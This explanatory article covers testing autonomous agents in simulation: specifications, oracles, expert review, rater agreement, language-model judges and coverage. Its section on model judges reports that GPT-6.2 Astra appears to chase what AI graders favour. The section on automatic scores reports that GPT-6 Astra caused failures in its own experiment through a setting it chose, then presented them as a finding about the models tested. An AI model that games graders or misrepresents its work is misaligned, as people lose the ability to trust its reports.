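# Verifying and validating the behaviour of autonomous agents in simulation

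## What is being checked when an agent is tested in simulation?

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses actions without step-by-step human direction. Examples include a self-driving car, a program that flies the enemy aircraft in a pilot's training exercise, and a language model that answers customers and can issue refunds. Before deploying such a system, its developers usually run it in a simulator, a program that stands in for the agent's environment, including any people, vehicles or software in it. They try to judge from the agent's behaviour in the simulator how it will behave once deployed.

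The most obvious reason to test an agent in simulation is safety. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that real-world testing can be too dangerous while a system is still in development. A prototype car, for example, can't safely be tested thousands of times on real pedestrians. Testing software agents carries milder risks. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service agent, rejects tests on live business systems because they would involve sensitive data and uncontrolled side effects. Simulation also costs less, since a run needs some computer time while a road test needs a car, a driver and a closed track. Simulated tests are also repeatable. In *Ludi 0.1* (2026), which describes a robot that talks with people and fetches things for them, a hash (a short identifying code) fixes the layout of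 every simulated home, so the team can reproduce any test exactly.

### A short history

Simulators were used to train people before they were used to test machines. Armed forces built them for crews to practise in. The crews needed opponents, and programs gradually came to control the opposing tanks and aircraft. By the 1990s the US military relied on simulation enough to regulate it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2003) replaced an April 1996 instruction on the same subject.

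Robotics brought agents whose mistakes had physical consequences. In 1999 NASA let a program named Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 probe, and two parts of the program locked up waiting for each other because of a coincidence of timing that had never occurred in testing. A large body of research on checking robots followed, but much of it stayed in the laboratory. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a review of 195 studies by Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, found very little evidence of industrial use. Simulation is now a standard step before driving agents go on the road, according to *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026). Language-model agents are the newest kind. Their simulated world often contains no physics, only a second language model acting as the customer and a database standing in for the shop.

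### The closed loop

A test alternates between two programs, the simulator and the agent. The simulator produces an observation, such as a camera image or a customer's message, and the agent chooses an action in response. The simulator then works out what the action changes, moves its clock forward and produces the next observation. This repeats until the run ends. A log records the observations and actions in order.

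One execution of the agent is a *run*, and its log is the *trace*. The *scenario* describes the starting conditions and events that the simulator presents. The disturbances that a tester may introduce into a scenario include sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather, according to the Stanford AI Lab. The same scenario can give different traces because simulators and agents both often draw random numbers. *AutonomyLens* (2026), a testing system for autonomous vehicles, therefore fixes the random seeds and the schedule of events so that the outcomes of different runs can be compared.

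The loop is closed because the agent's action affects what it observes next. In an open-loop test, the agent only responds to recorded data, so it never faces the consequences of its mistakes. For example, if a driving agent is shown footage from a car whose human driver braked, the car will be moving more slowly in the next frame whatever the agent chose. Both kinds of test are common. One survey that Araujo and colleagues discuss counted 37 driving datasets for open-loop testing and 22 virtual environments for closed-loop testing.

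When the simulated world includes people and software, it matters what information each of them has. In *CARE*, the simulated customer receives a goal, some initial knowledge and rules for reacting. The simulated business system holds the state of the orders and a schedule of events. The agent gets only the information it would have in normal operation, and no participant has access to the criteria for passing. The simulator can also be a language model. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a simulator in which a language model proposes the next observation and rules update a stored record of the world's state.

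### A car and a crossing

A car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian crossing. It takes 0.5 s to react, covering 13.9 × 0.5 ≈ 6.9 m, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The braking distance from speed *v* at deceleration *a* is *v*²/(2*a*), here 13.9²/12 ≈ 16.1 m, so the car needs about 23 m to stop. A crossing with one pedestrian is a familiar test case. Corso (2021) used one to test a rule-based driving policy in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*.

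Suppose the pedestrian steps off the kerb when the car is 30 m away. A much shortened trace of the run looks like this:

| Time since the step (s) | Distance to crossing (m) | Speed (m/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 30.0 | 13.9 | keep speed |
| 0.5 | 23.1 | 13.9 | brake |
| 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.9 | brake |
| 2.5 | 7.3 | 1.9 | brake |
| 2.8 | 7.0 | 0.0 | hold |

If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 20 m away and the rest of the scenario stays the same, the car brakes just as hard but reaches the crossing after 1.8 s, still moving at about 6 m/s (22 km/h). By then the pedestrian, walking at 1.4 m/s, has covered 2.5 m and is still in the lane.

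### Saying precisely what the agent must do

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do. In the crossing example, the car must never touch the pedestrian. This requirement concerns the car and the pedestrian together, so nobody can check it by examining the car alone. Corso and colleagues make this point generally, using nearly the same requirement. The specification also does not determine who is to blame. The collision from 20 m breaks it, although braking at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay could not have prevented the collision, whereas a slower approach might have.

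Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Araujo and colleagues found its variants to be the most common way of expressing requirements in the studies they reviewed. Three operators do most of the work:

- *Always*: the condition holds at every moment from now on. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives the example "always stay below 50 km/h".
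- *Eventually*: the condition holds at some later moment, as in "eventually turn left".
- *Until*: one condition holds at least up to the moment when another becomes true. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) reads the British stop-sign rule this way: the car stays stopped at the junction until there is a safe gap.

If *d* is the gap in metres between the car and the pedestrian, and the box symbol means "always", the specification for the crossing is

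□ (*d* > 0)

At every moment of the run, the gap is greater than zero. (The smallest value that *d* reaches can also serve as a robustness score, a number for how comfortably a run satisfied the rule or how badly it broke it.)

One moment with *d* = 0 refutes this formula, and the trace up to that moment is the evidence. A formula with "eventually" is harder to refute, because a car that has not passed the crossing when the run ends might have passed it a minute later. A deadline removes this difficulty. One example formula from Corso and colleagues requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, and a run of 100 seconds is long enough to show whether it does.

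A run can also satisfy a rule without testing it. Under Saha and colleagues' rule for overtaking a bicycle, a car that starts a safe distance behind the bicycle and later gets in front must keep a safe distance until it is in front. A car that never overtakes satisfies this rule, but the tester learns nothing about how it overtakes. The same problem arises in the crossing example whenever the pedestrian stays on the kerb.

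Specifications cover whole traces because some violations can't be seen in any single action. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that arranges medical evacuation flights. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft over the line. Each step looks admissible by itself, but the combined result is that an aircraft marked as medical carries ammunition.

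### Who decides that a run was acceptable?

A test needs some way to decide whether the behaviour recorded in the trace is correct. Software testers call this an *oracle*, and the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input is the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "oracle" to William Howden in 1978. A formal specification can serve as an oracle, and so can an earlier version of the program if the tester expects the new version to behave the same way. A crash indicates incorrect behaviour under almost any specification. Where none of these is enough, a person has to judge.

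An oracle can wrongly accept a run or wrongly reject one. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable. They write that, in general, no oracle is both. An oracle for the crossing that measures the gap every half second could miss a brief contact, because at full speed the car moves about 7 m between measurements. An oracle that treats a circle one metre wide around the pedestrian as her body would fail some runs in which the car never touched her.

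The problem is worse for language-model agents, because there may be no single right answer to compare with. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the same query can produce different but equally acceptable responses, and that what is acceptable may depend on who is asking. Many testers therefore use another language model as the judge, but its verdicts then need checking too. One such system in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) retrieves similar cases labelled by humans and gives them to the judging model as a guide, so its verdicts depend on how good and relevant those cases are.

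Even a mechanical oracle can fail without anyone noticing. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for agents that call software tools. Its oracle compares the database at the end of a run with the database that a reference solution would have produced. To generate the reference result, it resets the database, runs the reference solution, and leaves the result in place. Chen's own test program read the database after this step, so it often graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. It recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%, and a different agent had the highest success rate. The benchmark's own program reads the verdict earlier and does not have this error.

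### Two words and two questions

*Verification* checks that the agent meets its specification, while *validation* checks that the specification and the agent serve the real need. NASA's systems engineering handbook relates verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation to the intended purpose in the intended environment.

The crossing example shows why verification alone is not enough. A car that stays parked for ever satisfies □ (*d* > 0) but is useless, and few people would accept a car that satisfies it by stopping ten centimetres from the pedestrian every time. The formula also omits a legal duty that a car can break without coming near anyone. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019), which translates rules from the Vienna Convention into temporal logic, includes the duty to stop for pedestrians who are using a crossing *or intend to use it*.

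Usage varies. Corso and colleagues draw the same distinction but call most of what they survey "validation", to emphasise tests of complete prototypes in a simulated operating environment. Engineers also apply both words to the simulator, which is even more confusing because "we validated it in simulation" can be mistaken for "we validated the simulation". The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines verification as determining that a simulation matches its developer's description of it, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use.

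Testing an agent in simulation therefore involves checking both whether the agent behaves correctly in the simulator and whether the simulator is a fair stand-in for reality. Suppose the simulated road always allows braking at 6 m/s², while the real road is wet and allows only 4 m/s². The stopping distance grows from 23 m to 31 m. In the simulator, the car that began 30 m away stops with 7 m to spare, but on the wet road it enters the crossing at about 3 m/s. Nothing was wrong with the trace, the specification or the oracle, and more runs on the same simulated road would not have revealed the problem. *Simulator validity* is how closely a simulator matches the real setting for a stated purpose, and establishing it takes evidence from outside the simulator. A simulator with poor tyre physics may still be adequate for testing whether a car recognises a stop sign.

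### What kind of statement comes out

The main ways of checking an agent can all start from the same car at the same crossing, but they lead to different kinds of claims.

Expert review produces an opinion. For example, a driving instructor watches some recorded runs and says the car brakes later than a careful driver would. Coverage-based testing produces a count, such as 180 tried out of 200 combinations of walking speed and stepping-out distance. Automated search for failures, or *falsification*, aims to find a counterexample, such as the pedestrian who steps out at 20 m. A regression suite, a fixed set of scenarios that developers rerun after each change, produces a comparison. For example, the new version stops half a metre later than the old one in six scenarios out of fifty.

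Formal verification produces a proof about a model of the agent. In the crossing example, a few lines of algebra show that a car which reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h will stop short of the crossing whenever the pedestrian steps out more than 23.1 m ahead of it. The proof covers every such distance, including those not simulated, but it depends on the model's figures for reaction time and braking. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the trace during a run, and its result applies only to that run up to that point. It can show, for example, that the gap has stayed above zero so far.

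Some of these statements can help establish a further one, about how probable failure is. Corso and colleagues treat estimating this probability as a separate goal from finding a failure, because it requires a model of how likely each disturbance is in the real environment. A search may find the pedestrian at 20 m within minutes, but the tester still won't know whether she appears once in a hundred crossings or once in a million. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification, failure probabilities, formal methods and runtime monitoring in one framework.

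## What can experts learn by watching an agent's runs?

The formula for the crossing doesn't cover whether the car brakes as a careful driver would, and capturing that would take many more formulas. A driving instructor can judge it from a few recorded runs. An *expert reviewer* is a person who knows the task and judges the agent's runs, live or from recordings. The reviewer acts as the oracle and can object to the specification as well as to the car. For example, an instructor might fail a car that never touches anyone but frightens people on the pavement.

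### Judging the agent, or doing the task

The most common form of expert review is *face validation*, in which experts watch the behaviour and say whether it looks reasonable. *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, Darken and McGinnis, 2004) reports that the US military routinely uses it for simulated soldiers. There is no equation for what a soldier should do next, so engineers can't check a simulated soldier's behaviour the way they can check a simulated shell against the laws of physics.

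Alternatively, the expert can do the task. In the late 1990s, researchers who worked on training simulations proposed putting an expert into the same simulated situation as the agent and comparing what the two did. Suppose an instructor drives the simulated car towards the crossing, sees a pedestrian near the kerb and slows to 30 km/h (8.3 m/s). At that speed the car travels about 4.2 m while the instructor reacts and 5.8 m while braking, so it can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead. The agent arrives at 50 km/h and can't stop in time. By comparing the two traces, experts can see that the agent made its mistake before the pedestrian moved, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about slowing down near people on the kerb.

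The comparison gets harder as the run goes on. Because the loop is closed, the instructor and the agent soon face different situations. When each is 40 m from the crossing, the agent is 2.9 s away and the instructor 4.8 s. Testers can show the agent the situations that the instructor met, but that is an open-loop test, with the weakness described earlier. Good drivers also differ, and a second instructor might keep to 40 km/h with a foot over the brake. Testers therefore need several experts, because a gap between the agent and one expert means little if the experts differ from each other by as much.

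### Blinding, scales and agreement

Experts who know that a run comes from an experimental program may look harder for faults, or forgive more of them. *Blinding* means hiding such facts from the people whose reactions or judgements count. When comparing two agents, for example, the tester can shuffle the recordings and label them with code numbers.

The tester must also choose a rating scale. The simplest is pass or fail. Scales with more points, usually five or seven, let reviewers make finer distinctions, but one instructor may give a 3 to a run that another would give a 4. The tester can reduce this problem by describing what each point means. At the crossing, a 1 might mean that the car stopped within a metre of the pedestrian or hit her, a 3 that it stopped in good time but braked hard from full speed, and a 5 that it slowed before she stepped out.

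Even with a good scale, it is worth checking how far reviewers agree, and raw percentages can mislead. Suppose two instructors watch the same 100 runs and each passes 90. They agree on 82 passes and 2 failures, which makes 84% agreement. But two people who each passed 90% of runs at random would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

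Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The instructors' score is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11. Both instructors failed only 2 of the 18 runs that at least one of them failed.

Cohen's kappa suits two fixed reviewers who sort every run into categories. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sets out the alternatives. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing ratings, and on a five-point scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The *intraclass correlation* is for continuous scores, such as marks out of 100, and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between runs. One version of it also counts it as disagreement when one reviewer marks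 every run ten points lower than another. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

Researchers often skip this step. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 of them report no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they aren't a random sample, and some of the 26 rely on automatic graders. Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, two instructors who trained at the same school may share a blind spot and still have a very high kappa.

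### 182 officers watch a simulated village

Goerger and colleagues tested face validation on 182 US Army infantry officers. They were lieutenants and captains with experience of urban warfare, on a career course at Fort Benning, Georgia. In groups of 20 to 30, they watched a projected map on which simulated soldiers attacked and defended a training village of 28 buildings. The researchers gave each officer 159 questions on worksheets adapted from the Army's forms for assessing real soldiers. The questions began with small subtasks and built up to four overall verdicts. Some officers marked pass or fail, and others used a five-point or seven-point scale. The researchers told some officers that they were watching real soldiers' performance and others that it was a simulation.

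The researchers then looked for four patterns in the answers, which they defined as biases:

| Bias | What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Gave overall verdicts out of line with their own ratings of the parts | 55 (30%) |
| Anchoring | Stuck to an early verdict in over 90% of later answers, despite contrary evidence | 30 (16%) |
| Performance | Gave no definite answer to 20% or more of the questions | 23 (13%) |
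| Contrast | Became markedly harsher or more lenient partway through | 5 (3%) |

In all, 97 officers (53%) showed at least one of these patterns, but the definitions are broad, so the figure is probably better read as the share of officers whose answers deserved a second look. One officer answered only 16 of the 159 questions because he felt the simulation gave him too little information. Goerger and colleagues count this as a bias, though he may well have been right. An officer may also depart from the average of his own ratings because he thinks one blunder outweighs ten small successes, and Goerger and colleagues themselves suggest letting experts give some items more weight.

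The disagreement between officers is harder to explain away, because they had all seen the same figures move around the same map. Their ratings were inconsistent on 50 of the 159 items (31%).

The choice of scale made a large difference. Goerger and colleagues converted every answer to a number between 0 and 1. On the four overall questions, the groups that marked pass or fail gave average scores between 0.78 and 0.94, while the groups with finer scales gave averages between 0.43 and 0.70. The study counts an average of about 0.67 or more as a verdict that the behaviour is valid. By that rule the pass/fail groups accepted the simulated soldiers on every overall question, and the other groups did so in only 2 of 16 averages. (The paper is inconsistent about which code stands for the five-point scale and which for the seven-point scale, so its figures can't support a comparison between those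 two.)

Part of this gap may come from the different rating scales. An officer who finds the behaviour just about good enough has to record a 1 on a pass/fail form, but the same opinion might translate to about 0.6 on a finer scale. The two groups' opinions may therefore be closer than their averages. If a team accepts a simulation whenever its average rating clears a threshold, the choice of form could determine whether the simulation passes.

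When the researchers removed the 97 officers, the average answer to the first overall question rose from 0.68 to 0.80, and the average error against the study's answer key fell by 49%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the officers' own answers determined who was removed, so some gain in consistency was almost guaranteed. The removal also excluded about 60% of the officers using the finer scales but only about 30% of those marking pass or fail, who had given higher scores from the start.

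Whether the officers believed they were watching real or simulated soldiers made no significant difference to how many showed a bias, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse forms designed for people. As remedies for bias, Goerger and colleagues recommend training reviewers with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, describing the points of the scale, and using software that warns reviewers when their overall verdict doesn't fit the ratings beneath it. *Validating computational human behavior models* (Goerger, 2004), the doctoral thesis from the same project, also concludes that bias significantly affects the ratings and that the choice of scale can reduce the effect.

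### Fighter pilots and machine-made opponents

Describing the levels of a rating scale can be difficult. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, used machine learning to generate behaviour for the enemy aircraft in a Dutch air-combat simulator, and wanted to know whether it was as suitable for training as behaviour that professionals had written. Toubman and former instructor pilots looked for incidents to mark each level of a rating scale, but couldn't find satisfactory ones. Each incident had to be objectively observable and had to show how well the enemy had performed over the whole simulation.

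The final questionnaire uses a five-point scale from "never" to "always" to ask how often each of eight behaviours occurred, such as the enemy forcing the pilots to change their tactical plan or flying with realistic motion. A ninth item asks whether the enemy tested the pilots' tactical skills. This format leaves the difficult task of recognising "intelligent" behaviour to the expert.

Toubman compared four machine-learned versions of the enemy with four professionally written ones, each controlling a team of four aircraft. Sixteen serving pilots and one former pilot flew against them in teams of four, in random order and without knowing which kind they faced, which produced 33 recordings. Toubman had hoped that each assessor would rate all 33 in three hours, but a trial with two instructors showed that this was impossible. The final set had 16 recordings, and five qualified weapons instructors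 rated ten each.

The trial also showed that reviewers may lack the background they need to judge an agent. The two instructors said they couldn't judge how intelligent the enemy was, or how well it tested the pilots, without knowing how experienced the pilots were, so Toubman gave the assessors that information.

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to show that two sets of ratings are alike. It assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, which a small data set rarely does. Suppose instructors rate five runs by a new driving agent and five by a trusted one. The new agent averages 3.4 out of 5 and the trusted one 3.8, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The test finds no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the new agent's average minus the trusted agent's runs from about −1.9 to +1.1, so the new agent could be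 nearly two points worse.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and starts by assuming that the true difference between the averages μ_A and μ_B is at least that large:

H₀: μ_A − μ_B ≤ −δ or μ_A − μ_B ≥ δ

The tester then uses two one-sided tests, one for each half of this assumption. If both halves are rejected, the tester can conclude that the difference lies between −δ and δ. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. With δ = 0.5, the five-run example fails because its interval extends from about −1.6 to +0.8. With 200 ratings for each agent and averages only 0.1 apart, the interval would be about 0.33 wide and would fit easily.

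Toubman found equivalence on six of the nine items, including realistic motion, intelligence and the overall test of the pilots' skills. A follow-up test found a difference on two of the other three. The machine-learned enemies more often came close enough that the pilots had to take them into account, and they reacted more often to the zone in which the pilots' missiles could hit. For the last item, whether the pilots could fire without being threatened, the data showed neither equivalence nor a difference. An ordinary test for a difference, used alone, would have given "no significant difference" on this item, which a hasty reader could mistake for equivalence.

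The margin is the weak point of the analysis. It should reflect how large a difference would matter in training. Toubman had no figure from a regulator or earlier study, so he calculated the margin from the number of ratings and their spread, which means that noisier ratings produce a wider margin. The test also assumes that ratings are independent, but five people supplied all of them, and ratings from the same person are not independent. Toubman told Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, that the assessment confirmed the generated behaviour to be at least as good as the handwritten behaviour. That is a stronger claim than equivalence on six items out of nine. The study also did not measure whether pilots learned more or less from enemies that came closer more often.

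### Language models as judges

It is hard to book five weapons instructors, so many testers of language-model agents have another language model fill in the rating form. They then need to know how closely the model's ratings match those of experts.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the mental-health company Spring Health, describes a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. One language model plays the person seeking help and another rates the conversation. Fifteen licensed clinicians also rated an early set of conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each one. The model's rating matched a clinician's in 60% of cases on whether the chatbot was supportive and collaborative, but in only 41% on whether it asked directly about suicide. The team did not correct these figures for chance agreement. The model was also more lenient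 than the clinicians. It rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice 143 times when the clinician rated it as a missed opportunity or neutral, while the two agreed on best practice 162 times.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other. If three clinicians give three different ratings, no judge can match them all, so part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in the clinicians' ratings rather than from the model. Belli and colleagues have since revised the rating form and the judge, and plan to train the clinicians before the next comparison.

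A model's shortfall is easier to see when human experts agree well. Caban reports a study by Gurram in which two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.835 with each other. A single judge, the small model GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.567 against the humans, and a panel of three models reached only 0.432. A program that looked for matching text scored 0.049, hardly better than chance. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a current one might do better, but the panel's lower score shows that adding judges doesn't necessarily help.

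How well language models judge depends a good deal on the question. Caban had three models classify 55 papers that he had also classified himself. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.834 on which agreement statistic a paper reports, an answer printed in the paper itself. Alpha fell to 0.536 on whether that statistic suited the study's design, which takes judgement to answer. The models also had to quote the sentence behind each answer, and 8–10% of the quotations did not exist in the paper. For the crossing, the difference in agreement suggests trusting a model judge more with "did the car stop before the line?" than with "did it drive considerately?".

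A judge can be consistently wrong, so repeating its judgement is no substitute for a second opinion. Caban's three models gave the same answer to the first question in 95–100% of repeated runs, but those answers could still be wrong. Four of the papers in the survey mistakenly apply statistics for agreement between raters to repeated runs of one model.

Another risk is that agents learn to produce what model judges rate highly. The commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will favour, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement. If it is right, a model judge will overrate agents that have adapted to model judges, and only a comparison with human experts would reveal the error.

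### What experts catch and automatic scores miss

Automatic scores can be wrong in ways that a person would spot at once. Caban cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in a benchmark, though an airline clerk watching those runs would have failed them.

Subtler failures take more expertise to spot. The research group Epoch AI gives AI models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The tasks are real rather than simulated, but the grading is still expert review. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer.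 It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that tested only whether the experiment had run and the report contained results could easily have passed this work, but a researcher can see that the output limit caused the failures.

In the same evaluation, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 and an expert human designer the same brief for a chart, and gave the model many examples of the house style. The designer's chart was clean and simple, while the model's had too much information to communicate well. The difference is easy to see when the charts are side by side, but it would be hard to write a rule in advance that separates them.

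Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models produced work that met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

An average score can mislead even when experts do the scoring. Hong and colleagues point out that a task meeting 65% of the requirements has failed, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. Similarly, a car that hits a pedestrian might score 75% on a four-item form if it gets full marks for smoothness, signalling and lane position.

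### What a reviewer can't see

Experts watching a run see only what the agent does, and it can do the right thing for the wrong reasons. A car might stop for a pedestrian because it has mistaken her for a cyclist, and the recording would look the same as if it had identified her correctly. Experts also can't tell from a run on a dry road whether the same car would stop before the crossing on a wet one.

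Language makes this worse, because people tend to take fluent speech as a sign of competence. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn against this in simulations that use language models as stand-ins for people. They cite Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a program and has to say which is the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Taillandier and colleagues argue that believable conversation does not establish that a model makes decisions as people do, and that a simulation that assumes it does may fail once conditions change. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't check whether a refund was allowed may give a good rating to a customer-service agent that explains it politely and clearly.

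Reviewers also see few runs; Toubman's assessors watched ten each. If an agent fails in one run out of a thousand, a reviewer who watches 50 randomly chosen runs has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). An instructor can learn a lot from the same 50 runs about how the car usually approaches a crossing. But if the pedestrian stays on the kerb in 45 of them, the instructor has seen the car deal with a pedestrian on the road only five times.

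## How much of the range of situations has a test campaign covered?

An instructor who watches 50 runs may not notice that the pedestrian stayed on the kerb in 45 of them. A simple count would show it. A *coverage criterion* is a list of things that a test campaign should exercise, with a rule for deciding when a run has exercised one of them. The result is a fraction:

coverage = items exercised / items listed

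If the list holds ten stepping-out distances and the campaign has tried eight, coverage is 80%, and the tester knows which two distances to try next. People who test driving systems often use such figures to decide when they have tested enough to stop, according to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024). Coverage doesn't measure the car's performance. A run at 20 m counts as covering that distance whether it ends in a collision or a smooth stop.

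### What goes on the list

| Criterion | What the tester lists | An item for the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Statements in the agent's program | The line that commands an emergency stop |
| Requirements coverage | Rules in the specification | Stop for a pedestrian who intends to cross |
| Situation coverage | Circumstances outside the agent | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van |
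| Combination coverage | Sets of parameter values | 30 m together with 50 km/h |
| Behaviour coverage | Things the agent does | Slowing down before anyone steps out |

Code coverage is the easiest measure to collect, because a standard tool can record which statements ran. It is of little use for an agent that relies on a neural network, since the program is mostly arithmetic on learned numbers and almost any input runs all of it. In one test, ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code but activated less than 34% of the network's units. *DeepXplore* (2017), which reported this result, proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of units that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold.

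A rule counts towards requirements coverage only if at least one run tested it. The rule about overtaking a bicycle, for example, stays uncovered until the car overtakes one.

To measure situation coverage, somebody has to decide which situations to count. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict from a large study of ordinary drivers, including rear-end conflicts and turns across another car's path. To find out which of these a driving agent had met on the road, people labelled a small sample of video. A vision-language model trained on that sample labelled more, and a smaller model learned to predict the labels from the car's processed sensor data. This makes counting easy, but any mistakes in the labels carry over into the coverage figure.

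Behaviour coverage is harder to raise than the other kinds because, in a closed-loop simulation, the car decides how to respond to events. A tester can place a pedestrian behind a van but can't order the car to swerve, or control simulated people who make their own decisions. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian on a straight road, from random walkers to ones that planned ahead. Each test ended as soon as a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid her, since that is the case a tester wants to see. With few pedestrians on the road, the cleverer kinds did this sooner. They produced the most useful tests but had the lowest situation coverage, because their tests ended earlier and passed through fewer situations.

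### Counting combinations

Many failures need several circumstances at once. Here is the crossing scenario with six parameters:

| Parameter | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Light (day, dusk, night) | 3 |
| Road surface (dry, damp, wet, icy) | 4 |
| Distance at which the pedestrian steps out | 10 |
| Walking speed | 5 |
| Van parked beside the crossing (yes, no) | 2 |
| Speed of the car | 6 |

Ten runs are enough to try every value at least once. Trying every combination takes 3 × 4 × 10 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 7,200 runs. At a minute each, one computer would finish in five days, which is manageable. But four more parameters with five values each would multiply the number of runs by 625, and the same computer would need more than eight years.

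*Combinatorial testing* is a compromise. In its most common form, *pairwise* testing, every pair of values from two different parameters must occur in at least one run. The six parameters have 355 such pairs, and each run contains 15 of them, so coverage rises quickly. The minimum number of runs is 60, because there are 10 × 6 = 60 pairs of distance and car speed, and each run can contain only one of them.

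Suppose the car's software mistakes the pedestrian for a reflection, but only when she steps out at 30 m, the car is doing 50 km/h and the road is wet. A suite of 60 runs that covers every pair has exactly one run with both 30 m and 50 km/h. If the road is dry in that run, the car stops. It also stops in the runs that combine a wet road with 30 m at a different speed, or with 50 km/h at a different distance. The suite then has 100% pairwise coverage but misses the fault. Distance, car speed and road surface have 240 three-way combinations, so 60 runs leave at least 180 of them untried. Covering every combination of three values, for any three parameters, would take at least 10 × 6 × 5 = 300 runs, and even those could miss a fault that needs four values.

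Testers of driving systems usually measure coverage for one factor at a time or for combinations of two or three, according to Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*. They add that a table of parameters also works poorly when the number of road users changes. For example, six columns designed for one pedestrian have no place for a second pedestrian and a cyclist. Their alternative represents each traffic scene as a graph, in which the nodes are road users and the links record who is following, beside or facing whom. The tester draws small graphs of typical situations, such as two cars in one lane with a third beside them, and a program looks for those patterns in the larger scenes.

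Behaviour over time is harder to cover than the number of road users. The parameters fix when the pedestrian steps out, but she may then hesitate, turn back or start running. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates the static part of a scenario, where combinatorial methods work, from the dynamic part, which can develop in too many ways to test exhaustively.

### Coverage-driven verification of a robot

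Chip designers have long used coverage to steer testing as well as to measure it. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) applied their method to BERT2, a humanoid torso robot that hands objects to a person. The person calls the robot, which picks up the object, holds it out and waits for the person to say they are ready. The robot then checks whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. It should let go only if all three are true.

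The test system has four parts:

1. The *test generator* writes a sequence of actions for the simulated person, such as "call the robot, wait, say you are ready, look at the object". It then picks exact numbers at random from set ranges, for example the angle of the person's head.
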